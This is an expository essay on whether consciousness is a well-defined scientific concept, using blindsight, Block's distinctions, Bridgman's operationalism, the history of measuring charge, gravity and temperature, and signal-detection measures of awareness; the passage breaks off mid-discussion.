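# Is Consciousness a Well-Defined Scientific Concept?

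## What do people mean by "consciousness", and what is in dispute?

In everyday English, consciousness means being awake and aware of things. Scientists and philosophers also use the word more narrowly, for the state that a general anaesthetic takes away, awareness of one particular sight or sound, or the felt quality of an experience, such as the taste of a strawberry. In a 1902 article in the journal *Science*, Minot urged readers to take up consciousness as "a strictly biological problem". *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) quotes that article and cites a recent review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Researchers still disagree about whether the word names one thing that science can investigate or loosely covers many.

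The case of a patient known as D.B. shows that one use of the word can apply where another does not. Surgeons removed the visual cortex on the right side of his brain to take out a non-malignant tumour, which left him blind in the left half of his visual field. An eye surgeon, Michael Sanders, noticed that D.B. could find Sanders's outstretched hand more accurately than Sanders had expected. The psychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz then tested D.B. using a method from animal research, in which they showed him a stimulus on the blind side and made him choose between a few answers, whether or not he thought he had seen anything. In *Looking back*, Weiskrantz (2010) recalls that D.B. could reach for targets, tell how lines were oriented, and detect movement and simple shapes, all without acknowledging any awareness of them. The results surprised D.B. too. Weiskrantz named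 the condition blindsight.

Critics suggested that stray light from the stimulus might have spread into the part of the visual field where such patients can still see, or that islands of visual cortex had survived. Weiskrantz thinks later work has answered most of the early objections, but he warns that subtler artefacts remain possible.

D.B. was awake and talking to the experimenter, and his brain registered the targets well enough to guide his hand, but he said he saw nothing there. Whether he was conscious of the targets depends on which of these facts the word "conscious" refers to. A dreaming sleeper presents the opposite puzzle, because he has a vivid experience while his eyes are closed and he is unresponsive to most of what happens in the room.

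### Wakefulness, awareness of something, and self-awareness

In a hospital, "conscious" mostly means awake. Doctors judge it by signs such as whether the patient's eyes open, whether the patient responds sensibly to a spoken command, and how fast the patient reacts (*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness*). D.B. was fully conscious in this sense, while a patient in a coma is not. Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, call it creature consciousness because it belongs to the whole person or animal rather than to a particular mental state.

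Awareness of a particular content is different from wakefulness. A person may see a word flashed on a screen but miss it when it flashes more briefly, or when another image immediately follows and masks it, despite being wide awake both times. D.B. denied being conscious of the targets in this sense of the word. Cleeremans and colleagues make the contrast between the level of consciousness and its contents the first of three distinctions, and they report unsettled arguments about both. Some researchers think of levels as degrees on a single scale, while others describe several dimensions or a set of distinct global states. Researchers also disagree about whether levels and contents are fully separable. The vegetative state is the standard evidence that they can be separated, since these patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of being aware of anything.

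Sensitivity to the surroundings is not enough for awareness of this kind. A Venus flytrap responds to touch and a phone camera responds to light, but Cleeremans and colleagues see little reason to think either has experiences.

Their second distinction separates perceptual awareness from self-awareness. In the best-known test of self-awareness, experimenters put coloured spots on the foreheads and ears of anaesthetised chimpanzees, then let them see themselves in a mirror when they wake. Most chimpanzees between 7 and 15 years old try to wipe the spots off. Monkeys do not, and human babies start to do so only in the second half of their second year. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) reports these results and adds that, whatever the mirror shows about monkeys and dogs, no one should deny that they feel pain. Cleeremans and colleagues similarly write that few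 people doubt that dogs perceive things consciously, but that there is no convincing evidence that dogs reflect on themselves. People can also temporarily lose reflective self-awareness when a task absorbs them. The distinction is not sharp, though, because moods, emotions and the sense of owning one's body are ways of experiencing oneself without reflection.

Other writers divide the word's meanings differently. Berger, in *Kinds of Consciousness*, lists seven kinds. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, also lists seven things that a claim about consciousness might concern, but the two lists only partly overlap. Most people who study consciousness agree that the word covers several phenomena. They disagree about how the phenomena relate, and most of all about the one that remains once the others are set aside.

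### Phenomenal and access consciousness

The philosopher Thomas Nagel supplied the phrase that most people now use for the felt side of experience. In *What Is It Like to be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) argued that a creature has conscious mental states exactly when there is "something that it is like to be that organism", from the creature's own point of view rather than an observer's. He chose bats because nearly everyone grants that they have experiences, yet they find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries, a sense unlike any that humans have. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth, but this shows only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

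Nagel's formula does not provide a test for consciousness. He doubted that being conscious had any implications for how a creature behaves, and he argued that no description of what mental states do could capture consciousness, since the same description might fit a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing.

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished this felt side from another notion that is also called consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience: what it is like to see, hear, smell or be in pain. Access consciousness is the availability of a mental state's content for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access consciousness too.

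Block gives two examples of how phenomenal and access consciousness could occur separately. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. Block thinks the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but gained access consciousness of it only at noon. The second example is imaginary. A blindsight patient like D.B. learns to prompt himself, so that knowledge of what is in his blind field simply pops into his head, as the answer to a problem sometimes does, while he still insists that he sees nothing. This "superblindsighter" would have access to the information without any visual experience of it. Block says that he knows of no actual case and that his argument requires only that one be possible.

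Real blindsight patients guess about a stimulus only when an experimenter makes them, and they do not otherwise use what their brains have registered, so Block counts them as lacking both phenomenal and access consciousness of it. He admits that the guesses would count as access under a looser definition. The classification matters for his main target, a tempting argument about the function of consciousness. On that argument, the patients lack consciousness of the stimulus and also fail to use the information in reasoning or spontaneous action, so the function of consciousness must be to make information usable. Block objects that this is plainly the function of access, and that the argument does not show that experience has this function.

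Block called consciousness a "mongrel concept". In an interview with Neil Manson, he said that such a concept has no scientific unity and leads people to confuse different things. His historical example is a group of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who used one phrase, "degree of heat", for what are now called heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter when they asked which of two sources could melt paraffin, but source B came out hotter when they asked which melted more ice in a given time. Similarly, one referee of Block's own paper thought that only access deserved the name "consciousness", while another could not see why access should have it at all.

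Cleeremans and colleagues adopt the contrast as their third distinction, described informally as what consciousness feels like versus what it does. They note that laboratories have mostly studied what it does because that is easier. Not everyone accepts the distinction. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that Block and Nagel describe experience from the start in a way that rules out explaining it in other terms. They grant that people talk about what it is like to taste or feel something, but see little reason to conclude from this that experience resists explanation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes a concern among experimenters that the distinction divides a single graded phenomenon in two and defines one part as unmeasurable.

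### Three ways to define a term

Part of the dispute is about what a definition should do, and the word "fever" can illustrate three options. An operational definition fixes a term by the procedure that measures or detects what the term names. By such a definition, a person has a fever if a thermometer under the tongue reads 38 °C or more. The physicist Percy Bridgman made operational definitions famous in the 1920s. A theoretical definition fixes a term by what a theory takes the thing to be. On the usual medical theory, fever is a rise in the temperature at which the brain regulates the body, often in response to infection. A definition by example points to clear cases and clear non-cases. For instance, a parent lets a child feel the forehead of a brother with flu and says that this is a fever, and that skin hot from the sun is not.

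The three definitions can give different results. A marathon runner may well reach 38.5 °C at the finish while the brain's temperature setting stays the same. The runner then has a fever by the thermometer definition but not by the theoretical one.

All three kinds of definition appear in writing about consciousness. The psychologist Larry Jacoby and colleagues used an operational definition, inferring awareness from control. If people could not control an influence on their behaviour, it counted as unconscious. Global workspace theory provides a theoretical definition, on which a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems for memory, decision and speech. Definition by example is probably the most common. The philosopher John Searle picked out consciousness as the states of awareness that begin when a person wakes and last until dreamless sleep, coma or death. A researcher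 in EPFL's *Consciousness is the solution to a problem we don’t yet know* likewise starts from waking up and from going under an anaesthetic. People sometimes confuse the labels. *Ten Testable Properties of Consciousness* presents Searle's sentence as an "operational definition", although it describes no procedure.

Block thinks that Searle's way of pointing to consciousness takes in too many things at once. But Block too only points to it, with rough synonyms and examples, and says that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without going in a circle. Chalmers agrees in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), and compares trying to define it to trying to define matter or space in terms of something more basic.

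### The three claims

The dispute comes down to three claims, which need separate names because people often run them together.

- The definition claim: the word "consciousness" lacks the operational definition that terms such as gravity and charge have.
- The emergence claim: scientists should treat consciousness as an emergent, modelled property of brain activity.
- The mechanism claim: emergence without a mechanism explains nothing.

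The definition claim is about whether researchers have a procedure that fixes what they mean by "consciousness", as procedures are supposed to do in physics. It is compatible with the fact that Jacoby and colleagues wrote down a test. *Consciousness at sea* (Mikhalevich, 2025) traces the difficulty of measuring consciousness to disagreement about what it is. The claim sounds odd when the word means wakefulness, which hospital staff check routinely, and much more natural when it means subjective experience, such as what it is like to be a bat. Some people who accept the claim make the further claim that science should drop the word.

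"Emergent" means, roughly, that the whole has a property its parts lack, as a crowd can be densely packed though no one person can be. "Modelled" is more ambiguous. It may mean that consciousness is a quantity scientists put into their models to make sense of the evidence, or that the brain builds a model of itself and consciousness is a feature of that model.

In the mechanism claim, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce the thing to be explained. Much of the claim's force comes from what Chalmers calls the hard problem, the question of why brain processes come with any experience at all.

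In September 2026, *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (Bayne, 2026) raised the possibility that our understanding of consciousness is fundamentally wrong. Two months later, Matthias Michel, a professor at MIT, told *Nature* that people are "often troubled" by how vague that understanding remains, according to MIT News' *Why are we conscious?*.

A person can hold any one of the three claims and reject the other two. Chalmers comes close to holding only the definition claim. He thinks that experience resists definition and that evidence about it is hard to get outside one's own case. He also thinks that even a complete account of the brain's workings would not explain experience, so he would not treat it as a property that a model of the brain could capture. He hopes instead for fundamental laws that tie experience to physical processes. Someone who shares that hope may also reject the mechanism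 claim, arguing that such laws, like the basic laws of physics, would explain how experience arises even if no mechanism lay beneath them.

The emergence claim might appeal on its own to a working experimenter. She accepts the test that Jacoby and colleagues proposed as a sufficient definition, and she regards consciousness as a property that appears when brain activity takes on a certain pattern. If she can reliably identify the pattern, she counts that as an explanation. Doctors gave aspirin for fevers for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and she would say that "he took an aspirin" already explained why a patient's temperature fell.

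Her opponent thinks that pain is a kind of nerve activity, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. On this view, pain does not emerge from the activity, because the two are the same thing. He accepts patients' reports as the test for pain, so the claim about definition does not persuade him. But when a colleague says that consciousness "emerges" from the brain and cannot describe how, he replies that the colleague has explained nothing.

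## Do gravity and charge have the definition that consciousness lacks?

People who say consciousness lacks the kind of definition that gravity and charge have usually assume that physicists settled what those words mean by specifying how to measure them. Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who made operational definitions famous, thought physicists ought to work that way. One reason was his own laboratory work, in which he squeezed materials at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing pressure gauge broke down, so he had to build one new gauge after another and ask what "pressure" could mean where nobody yet knew how to measure it. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells this story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

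Relativity gave Bridgman another reason. Newton had declined to define time because he thought everyone knew what it was. Einstein asked how anyone could establish that two distant events happened at the same moment. His procedure was to stand halfway between them and see whether light from both arrives together. Observers in relative motion can get different answers, so "at the same time" has no meaning for distant events until someone specifies the observer. Bridgman concluded that physicists would never have needed Einstein's revolution if they had always defined their concepts by such procedures.

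### One procedure, one concept

Bridgman (1927) argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". His main example was length. A builder finds the length of a house by laying a measuring rod along it end to end and counting. A surveyor measuring a large piece of land measures a short base line with a tape, sights a distant point from both ends of it, and calculates the distance from the angles. If the base line is 100 metres long and the angles are 90 and 89 degrees, the point is about 5.7 kilometres away. Unlike the builder, she has to assume that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. Astronomers have only light to measure the distance to a star, and they cannot check the result with a rod.

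Bridgman called the builder's concept "tactual" and the surveyor's "optical", and held that strictly they need different names. For convenience, he accepted the single word "length" for both, as long as the procedures give the same numbers wherever both work. But he warned that more accurate instruments might show that the numbers differ.

He concluded that a question has no meaning if no operation could ever answer it. One of his examples was whether everything in the universe, rulers included, might be growing in the same proportion. He then gave readers fifteen questions to sort for themselves, including whether the sensation I call blue is the same as the one my neighbour calls blue. He did not give his own verdict on the blue question, and he had said at the start that the book would leave states of consciousness aside. But if meaning is nothing but procedure, as his rule implies, and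 no procedure exists for felt experience, then "phenomenal consciousness" is an empty phrase, and the claim that consciousness lacks a definition is enough to rule it out as a scientific concept.

Some psychologists embraced the rule. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote in the 1930s that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately". By this definition, the blindsight patient D.B. experienced the lines because he could tell how they were oriented, even though he insisted that he saw nothing. A scientist can use the word that way, but then she can't ask whether discrimination is a *good* test of experience, because the definition guarantees that it is. The philosopher Donald Gillies raised this objection against operationalism in general, arguing that if a procedure is the whole meaning of a concept, the procedure can't be wrong.

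Bridgman disliked what Stevens had done with his idea. Chang reports that Bridgman thought of scientific checking as something each person does for himself, "as private as my toothache", and that by 1936 he was privately telling people he wanted nothing more to do with Stevens. So even the founder of operational definitions did not think they required scientists to ignore private experience.

### Hempel's and Einstein's objections

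The philosopher Carl Hempel thought Bridgman's rule would make physics unworkable. Michigan Tech's lecture notes *Operationism* illustrate his argument with a textbook definition of charge, on which a body is charged if the leaves of an electroscope (two thin strips of metal foil) spread apart when the body comes near. A speck of oil carrying five surplus electrons will not visibly move the leaves. So under the rule, either the speck has no charge, or it has charge in another sense, defined by another instrument. Every new instrument would add another sense, and Hempel called the resulting set of concepts "practically unmanageable, but theoretically endless".

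He also thought Bridgman had misunderstood why scientists want concepts. They use them to state laws, and as they discover more laws, they revise the procedures they began with. Surveyors correct the readings of a metal rod on a hot day because they know metal expands. If a concept consisted only of the original procedure, it could never give anyone a reason to correct that procedure. Bridgman did list temperature among the precautions a careful measurer takes, but he did not explain where the precautions come from if length is nothing more than the procedure.

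In a 1949 volume of essays on Einstein's work, Bridgman accused him of abandoning the lesson of special relativity in his general theory. Einstein (1949), in *Einstein's Reply to Criticisms*, replied that a theory does not need a separate operational test for each of its assertions, since "this has never yet been achieved by any theory". He thought it was enough for the theory to have some testable consequences.

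The reasoning behind the reply appears a little earlier in the same text, in an imaginary conversation about whether measurement can test geometry. No real rod is perfectly rigid, so the measurer must correct for heat, bending and magnetism. She does this with laws of physics that physicists wrote using geometry, so she is testing the geometry and the laws together. Einstein doubted that any single concept in a theory needs its own justification if the theory as a whole makes sense of observations.

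In 1938 Bridgman admitted that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He also accepted that physicists need concepts they cannot measure directly, such as the stress inside a solid beam. His 1927 book already contained a better idea. According to Chang, Bridgman suggested that when physicists can reach an unobservable thing by several physically distinct operations, this is "what we mean by the reality of things not given directly by experience". He thought that stress inside a solid passed this test and that the electric field failed it, because the field could be detected only through the forces and charges that defined it. Few physicists would now agree with him about the field, but the test has held up much better than his sentence about synonyms.

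Bridgman's example was the spacing between layers of atoms in a crystal, which physicists calculate from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. The calculation relies heavily on a theory of light, and he admitted that this alone would make him uncomfortable. But the spacing and the crystal's density together give the weight of a single atom, and from such weights physicists can predict the density of other crystals that contain the same atoms. When they weigh those crystals, the predictions hold.

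### Charge

The definition of charge starts with comparisons of force. Suppose an experimenter holds a small charged ball, the test charge, 10 centimetres from body A and measures a force of 0.3 newtons between them. She replaces A with body B at the same distance and measures 0.9 newtons. She then says that B carries three times as much charge as A.

She then repeats the procedure using a test ball with twice the charge. Both forces double, to 0.6 and 1.8 newtons, so the ratio is still three. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays constant; that is a discovery about nature. If the ratio had changed with the test ball, B would have had a charge only relative to a particular test ball, and the definition would have been clear but useless.

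Coulomb's law puts numbers on the comparisons. The force between two small charged bodies is F = kq₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the charges in coulombs, r is the distance between them in metres and k is about 9 × 10⁹ in SI units. Two charges of one microcoulomb (10⁻⁶ coulombs) placed 10 centimetres apart therefore exert a force on each other of about (9 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶)/0.1² = 0.9 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple. The law can be tested by doubling the distance to 20 centimetres, which should reduce the force to a quarter, about 0.22 newtons.

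Starting in 1909, Robert Millikan measured charge by a different method. He sprayed tiny drops of oil between two metal plates and adjusted the voltage until the electric force on a drop balanced its weight. With plates 5 millimetres apart, a drop one thousandth of a millimetre in radius is held still by about 231 volts if it carries five extra electrons, about 289 if it carries four, and about 385 if it carries three. As the drop gains or loses electrons, the balancing voltage jumps between values like these because charge comes in whole multiples of the charge on one electron.

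Millikan's figure for the electron's charge was about 0.6 per cent too low. Around 1930, some physicists calculated the charge another way and got a slightly higher value. They used X-ray measurements of a crystal's spacing to work out how many atoms it contained, then took the known charge needed to deposit that many atoms from a solution and divided it by the number of atoms. Millikan had found the weight of each oil drop by timing its fall through air, so his result depended on the viscosity of air. Others measured the viscosity again and found that his figure for it was slightly off. Correcting it closed the gap, without anyone proposing that the two methods measured different kinds of charge.

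Since the late 1990s, physicists have also been able to count electrons one at a time onto a capacitor, a device that stores charge. A hundred million electrons on a 2-picofarad capacitor should produce about 8 volts, and careful experiments like this agree with the other methods to roughly one part in a million.

The official definition of the coulomb changed in 2019. Until then, the coulomb followed from the unit of current, which was defined by the force between two parallel wires. Standards bodies then fixed the charge of one electron at exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the same kind of change for several other units, which now rest on fixed values for constants of nature. Read strictly, Bridgman's thesis implies that physicists replaced one concept of charge with another on the day the new definition took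 effect. Physicists thought they had found a better way to fix the unit for the same quantity, and it is hard to see how they were mistaken.

The new rule does not make the routes agree by definition either. Before 2019 the constant k in Coulomb's law had an exact value by convention, but physicists now have to measure it, so measured forces could still conflict with electron counts. The fixed number sets only the size of the unit, and readers have to learn the laws to understand what charge is.

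### Gravity

"Gravity" is a less precise term than "charge". It can mean the acceleration of falling things (called g), the constant that sets the strength of attraction everywhere (called G), a force between masses, or the curvature of spacetime. The acceleration is the easiest of these to define by a procedure. You drop a stone, time its fall, and calculate g from the formula distance = ½gt². A stone that falls 4.9 metres in one second gives g = 9.8 metres per second per second. On the Moon's surface, g is 1.62.

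The Moon circles the Earth every 27.3 days at a distance of about 384,000 kilometres, which requires an acceleration towards the Earth of about 0.0027 metres per second per second, some 3,600 times smaller than the stone's. The Moon is also about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the Moon's acceleration should be about 60 squared, or 3,600, times smaller, as it is. Timing a stone and watching the Moon are very different operations, which by Bridgman's rule would define different concepts, and it took Newton's law to show that they concern the same thing.

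In 1915 Einstein replaced the theory behind all this with general relativity. In his theory, mass curves spacetime and the stone follows the straightest path available to it, with no force pulling it down. This drastically changed the account of what gravity is, yet the stone still takes one second to fall 4.9 metres and the Moon still takes 27.3 days. The two theories' predictions differ by tiny amounts, such as an extra 43 seconds of arc per century in the turning of Mercury's orbit.

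An operationalist could rightly point out that the measurements of gravity outlasted Newton's theory. Consciousness researchers can likewise hope that sound measurements will outlast the theory that inspired them. But the older measurements still count as measurements of gravity only because Einstein's theory, like Newton's, covers both a falling stone and the Moon.

Bridgman himself doubted the operational standing of general relativity's central notion, the curvature of spacetime. In 1927 he questioned whether it was close enough to physical experience ever to serve as a final explanation. Einstein's partial answer was that light signals can give the quantities that describe spacetime an operational footing, though only on scales large enough to ignore quantum effects. Einstein's theory also treats the way objects fall towards each other as a direct sign of curvature. Two balls dropped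 side by side in a vacuum, one metre apart, from a height of 490 metres would land about 0.08 millimetres closer together, because both head for the centre of the Earth. So Bridgman's worry had an answer, but physicists had accepted the theory long before they could test curvature with much precision. If they had needed an operational definition of its central notion first, general relativity would not have got started.

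Physicists still can't agree on the value of the gravitational constant, G. In April 2026 the US standards laboratory NIST reported the result of a ten-year attempt to repeat a French measurement from 2007. Both teams used a torsion balance, in which masses hang from a thin strip and twist it when other masses nearby attract them. They measured G in two ways, from how far the strip twisted and from the voltage needed to hold it still. The physicist Stephan Schlamminger was afraid that he would unconsciously steer his result towards the French one, so a colleague altered the data by a secret number and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger opened it at a conference in July 2024. The final figure for G was 0.0235 per cent below the French value.

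Recent measurements of G differ by about one part in 10,000, which is too much for ordinary experimental error. The most likely explanation is a mistake that nobody has noticed. Physicists treat the mismatch as a problem, which only makes sense if both teams were measuring the same quantity and at least one got it slightly wrong. If G were defined as whatever a given apparatus yields, the French and American values would both be correct, and there would be no mistake to find.

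### How people measured temperature before they could define it

Temperature is the closest of these cases to consciousness, because it began as a feeling. People knew hot from cold by touch, with no theory of what they were feeling. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman made thermometers to his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in the NYU lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*).

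The obvious remedy is a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature, but checking whether the boiling of water is one requires a thermometer that works. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a review of Chang's book on this history, notes that water does not always boil at the same temperature, even at constant air pressure.

The choice of liquid in a thermometer raises the same problem. Suppose a maker marks 0 and 100 on a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer, using ice and boiling water, and divides each scale evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44. At least one of the liquids must expand unevenly, but the maker would have to know the true temperature already to find out which. Philosophers call this the coordination problem: how can anyone know that a procedure measures the intended quantity, when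 such procedures are the only access to it?

The Swiss naturalist Jean-André De Luc tried to break this circularity in the eighteenth century by mixing water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should make water at 50, and mercury thermometers came closer to this reading than the alternatives did. His test assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which others doubted.

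In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how he made them, without trying to show that any of them was right. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities continued to agree. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, one situation can't have several incompatible temperatures merely because the instruments differ, so a type of thermometer that fails this test can be rejected. Passing does not prove that a type is correct. Lecture notes from NYU point out that Regnault never established that air expands evenly, and that his comparisons went up only to about 340 °C.

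An operational definition can be of little use, as the case of the English potter Josiah Wedgwood shows. His kilns were hot enough to melt glass and vaporise mercury, so he needed a new kind of thermometer. Clay shrinks when strongly heated, and he defined a temperature scale by that shrinkage, with zero at red heat. This was a faultless operational definition, since anyone with the right clay could follow it. But when he was pressed to convert his scale to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver to link the mercury and clay scales and got 21,877 °F for his air furnace, which was far too high.

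The chemist John Frederic Daniell built a rival instrument that relied on the expansion of platinum, but he also argued against Wedgwood's scale without using any instrument. He pointed out that silver melts very soon after it turns bright red, as chemists knew from ruining silver crucibles, while on Wedgwood's figures it melts at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. The modern figure for silver's melting point is about 1,763 °F, and Wedgwood's was well over 4,000 °F. Daniell relied on rough facts that everybody accepted, such as that a steady fire warms a pot steadily. By Chang's account, the rival methods that Wedgwood's critics favoured were each as shaky as Wedgwood's, but they agreed with one another.

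Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which people improve a concept and its measures by turns, using each to correct the other. For temperature, they begin with touch, then build a thermoscope, a device that shows whether something is getting hotter or colder but has no numbers. They trust it because it mostly agrees with touch. Then they find that lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice and cold to a hand that has been near a fire, while the thermoscope shows no difference, and they trust the thermoscope over touch. Later they add numbers and fixed points, and then make thermometers with better liquids and eventually with gases.

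Temperature had no theoretical definition until 1848, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined it by the amount of work that an ideal engine could get out of heat. By then people had been measuring temperature for more than two centuries, and the theory that explained heat as the motion of molecules was only beginning to win acceptance. Physicists later used Thomson's definition to correct the air thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who study this history accept that the reasoning is circular but deny that the circle is vicious, because the measures and the theory fit each other better each time around.

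### The standard for consciousness

Charge, gravity and temperature never had the kind of definition that consciousness is said to lack, if that means a procedure that settles the meaning once and for all. Each has several measures that rest on different assumptions and agree where they overlap, and laws that connect it with other things. This seems the right standard for consciousness too, and it is in some ways harder to meet than Bridgman's, since an operational definition is easy to write. For example, Edward Tolman, who studied rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding.

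The standard needs both laws and measures that agree. Agreement alone is not enough because measures of different quantities can agree, as when an adult's arm span is within a few centimetres of their height. Laws let scientists tell whether a second method measures the same quantity or a related one. They also let scientists find the source of the error when measures disagree, as physicists did when they traced an error in Millikan's result to his value for the viscosity of air. Without measures, the laws could not be tested.

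Physics may be an unfairly high standard for defining a concept. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt discuss concepts such as poverty, which have fuzzy boundaries and too many aspects to measure on a single scale. Researchers instead use several indices of poverty, choose the ones that suit their purpose, and do useful work with them. Consciousness may be similar. If so, the word would not name a single quantity, but scientists could still study what it covers. Psychologists from the 1950s onwards likewise used several provisional definitions at a time and expected to change them.

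The standard also allows consciousness researchers to start from an imperfect position, as the makers of thermometers did. They may use rough working definitions and postpone the real one, perhaps until very late. They have something like fixed points, since nearly everyone grants that an alert person looking at a bright red square is conscious of it, and that a patient under deep anaesthesia is conscious of nothing. These points may not be perfectly fixed, just as the boiling point was not, because some patients say afterwards that they dreamed. Cases in between are harder. D.B.'s reports and his guesses give conflicting evidence about whether he was conscious of a line on a screen, and nobody yet has a law like those physicists used to decide which reading to correct.

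## What happens when researchers try to measure consciousness?

Forced-choice tasks like D.B.'s give an objective measure of perception, because they record how well a person performs. D.B.'s denials gave a subjective measure, which relies on what people say about their own experience or confidence. Much of consciousness science consists of comparing the two. When someone performs well but says they saw nothing, researchers often infer that they perceived the stimulus unconsciously.

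Most of these experiments use healthy volunteers. A shape flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, then a jumble of lines, called a mask, replaces it and disrupts the brain's processing of the shape. According to *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge*, people typically have little or no awareness of the shape when the mask follows quickly, and are more likely to be aware of it when the mask comes later. The experimenter can therefore adjust the delay to make the shape easier or harder to see.

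### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose two volunteers, Ada and Ben, each complete 200 trials, and a faint shape appears on 100 of them. Ada says "seen" on 69 of the trials with a shape (hits) and 31 of the trials without one (false alarms). Ben has 50 hits and 16 false alarms. If we go only by their reports, Ben was conscious of the shape much less often than Ada.

Signal detection theory, which describes how people decide on uncertain evidence, gives a reason to doubt this. It assumes that the visual system produces a signal of some strength on every trial, even when the screen is blank, because nerve cells fire spontaneously. On blank trials the strengths follow a bell curve centred on zero. A shape adds a fixed amount to the signal, which moves the whole curve to the right. The two curves overlap, so a middling signal could come from either kind of trial, and the observer needs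 a criterion, a strength above which she answers "seen". The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For Ada, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, so d′ is about 1. For Ben, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1, so d′ is also about 1. They are equally good at telling a shape from a blank screen. Ada answers "seen" when the signal is at least 0.5 standard deviations above the blank-screen average, while Ben does so only when it is at least 1 standard deviation above.

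The numbers don't show why Ben waits. He may be cautious, or he may think "seen" means "seen clearly". This is called the criterion problem. The number of "seen" answers depends partly on the threshold people use for saying "seen", and experimenters can't directly check that everyone's threshold is the point where experience begins.

Sensitivity largely avoids the criterion problem, but it measures perception, which may not be the same thing as consciousness. In *Confidence in consciousness research*, the philosopher Matthias Michel distinguishes perception from the mere registering of information by brain cells. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond differently depending on which eye the light entered. People can't tell which eye it was, even after weeks of training, so their d′ is zero although their brains register the answer. A d′ above zero shows that the person can tell the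 difference, not just some of her cells. Some researchers doubt that unconscious perception exists, and they treat a d′ above zero as evidence of conscious perception. Michel thinks people probably judge each other this way in ordinary life, but blindsight convinces him that the inference is sometimes wrong.

Establishing that somebody perceives nothing is also difficult. If a volunteer guesses correctly on 52 of 100 trials, the score is consistent with pure chance, but also with a true success rate of 60 per cent, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Fisk and Haase (2015), in *Commentary on "Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task"*, warn that many demonstrations of unconscious perception have this weakness. If the test for awareness was too insensitive to detect a faint conscious perception, the result doesn't show that the perception was unconscious.

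### Asking people what they saw

The crudest subjective measure offers two answers, "seen" and "unseen". People who have had a vague impression have to put it somewhere, and they differ over where. In 2004, Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard tried to solve this by letting volunteers design the answers. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, describe how they did it. Volunteers looked at triangles, circles and squares that appeared for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, and worked out their own scale for how clear each experience was. Most ended up with four steps, which became the Perceptual Awareness Scale:

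1. No experience: no impression of the stimulus, and every answer feels like a guess.
2. Brief glimpse: a feeling that something appeared, with no idea what.
3. Almost clear experience: some aspects are more vivid than others, and the person is nearly certain of the answer.
4. Clear experience: no ambiguity and no doubt.

The extra steps can change the result. Overgaard and colleagues gave the scale to GR, a patient with a blind region in the upper right of her visual field, and concluded that she had degraded conscious vision there rather than none. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found this inconclusive because GR had done only 33 trials, spread over 11 locations and three durations, so her "unseen" answers may have come from the briefest flashes in the worst locations. They tested another patient with both kinds of report while trying to remove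 these problems, and the two kinds gave different results.

The choice of scale also affects theories. Researchers have long debated whether a sight enters consciousness all at once or by degrees, and according to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, studies have supported both views. Some of the best-known evidence for a sudden jump came from a 21-step scale with labels only at the ends, while several studies that found intermediate degrees used the Perceptual Awareness Scale.

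The criterion problem remains with four steps, because each step has its own boundary. Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, tested this by deliberately shifting the boundaries. Volunteers watched a rapid stream of striped textures and looked for a faint square that appeared for 30 milliseconds in some of them. The experimenters penalised missed squares in one condition and false alarms in the other, each time with an unpleasant tone and a small fine. They also told the volunteers to keep reporting what they actually experienced.

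The volunteers' average criterion moved from −0.59 when misses cost money to 0.60 when false alarms did, and every step of the scale shifted. Average sensitivity changed much less, from 1.29 to 1.59. At these averages, volunteers would report at least a glimpse on roughly 89 per cent of trials with a square and 48 per cent of trials without one when misses cost money, compared with 58 and 8 per cent when false alarms did.

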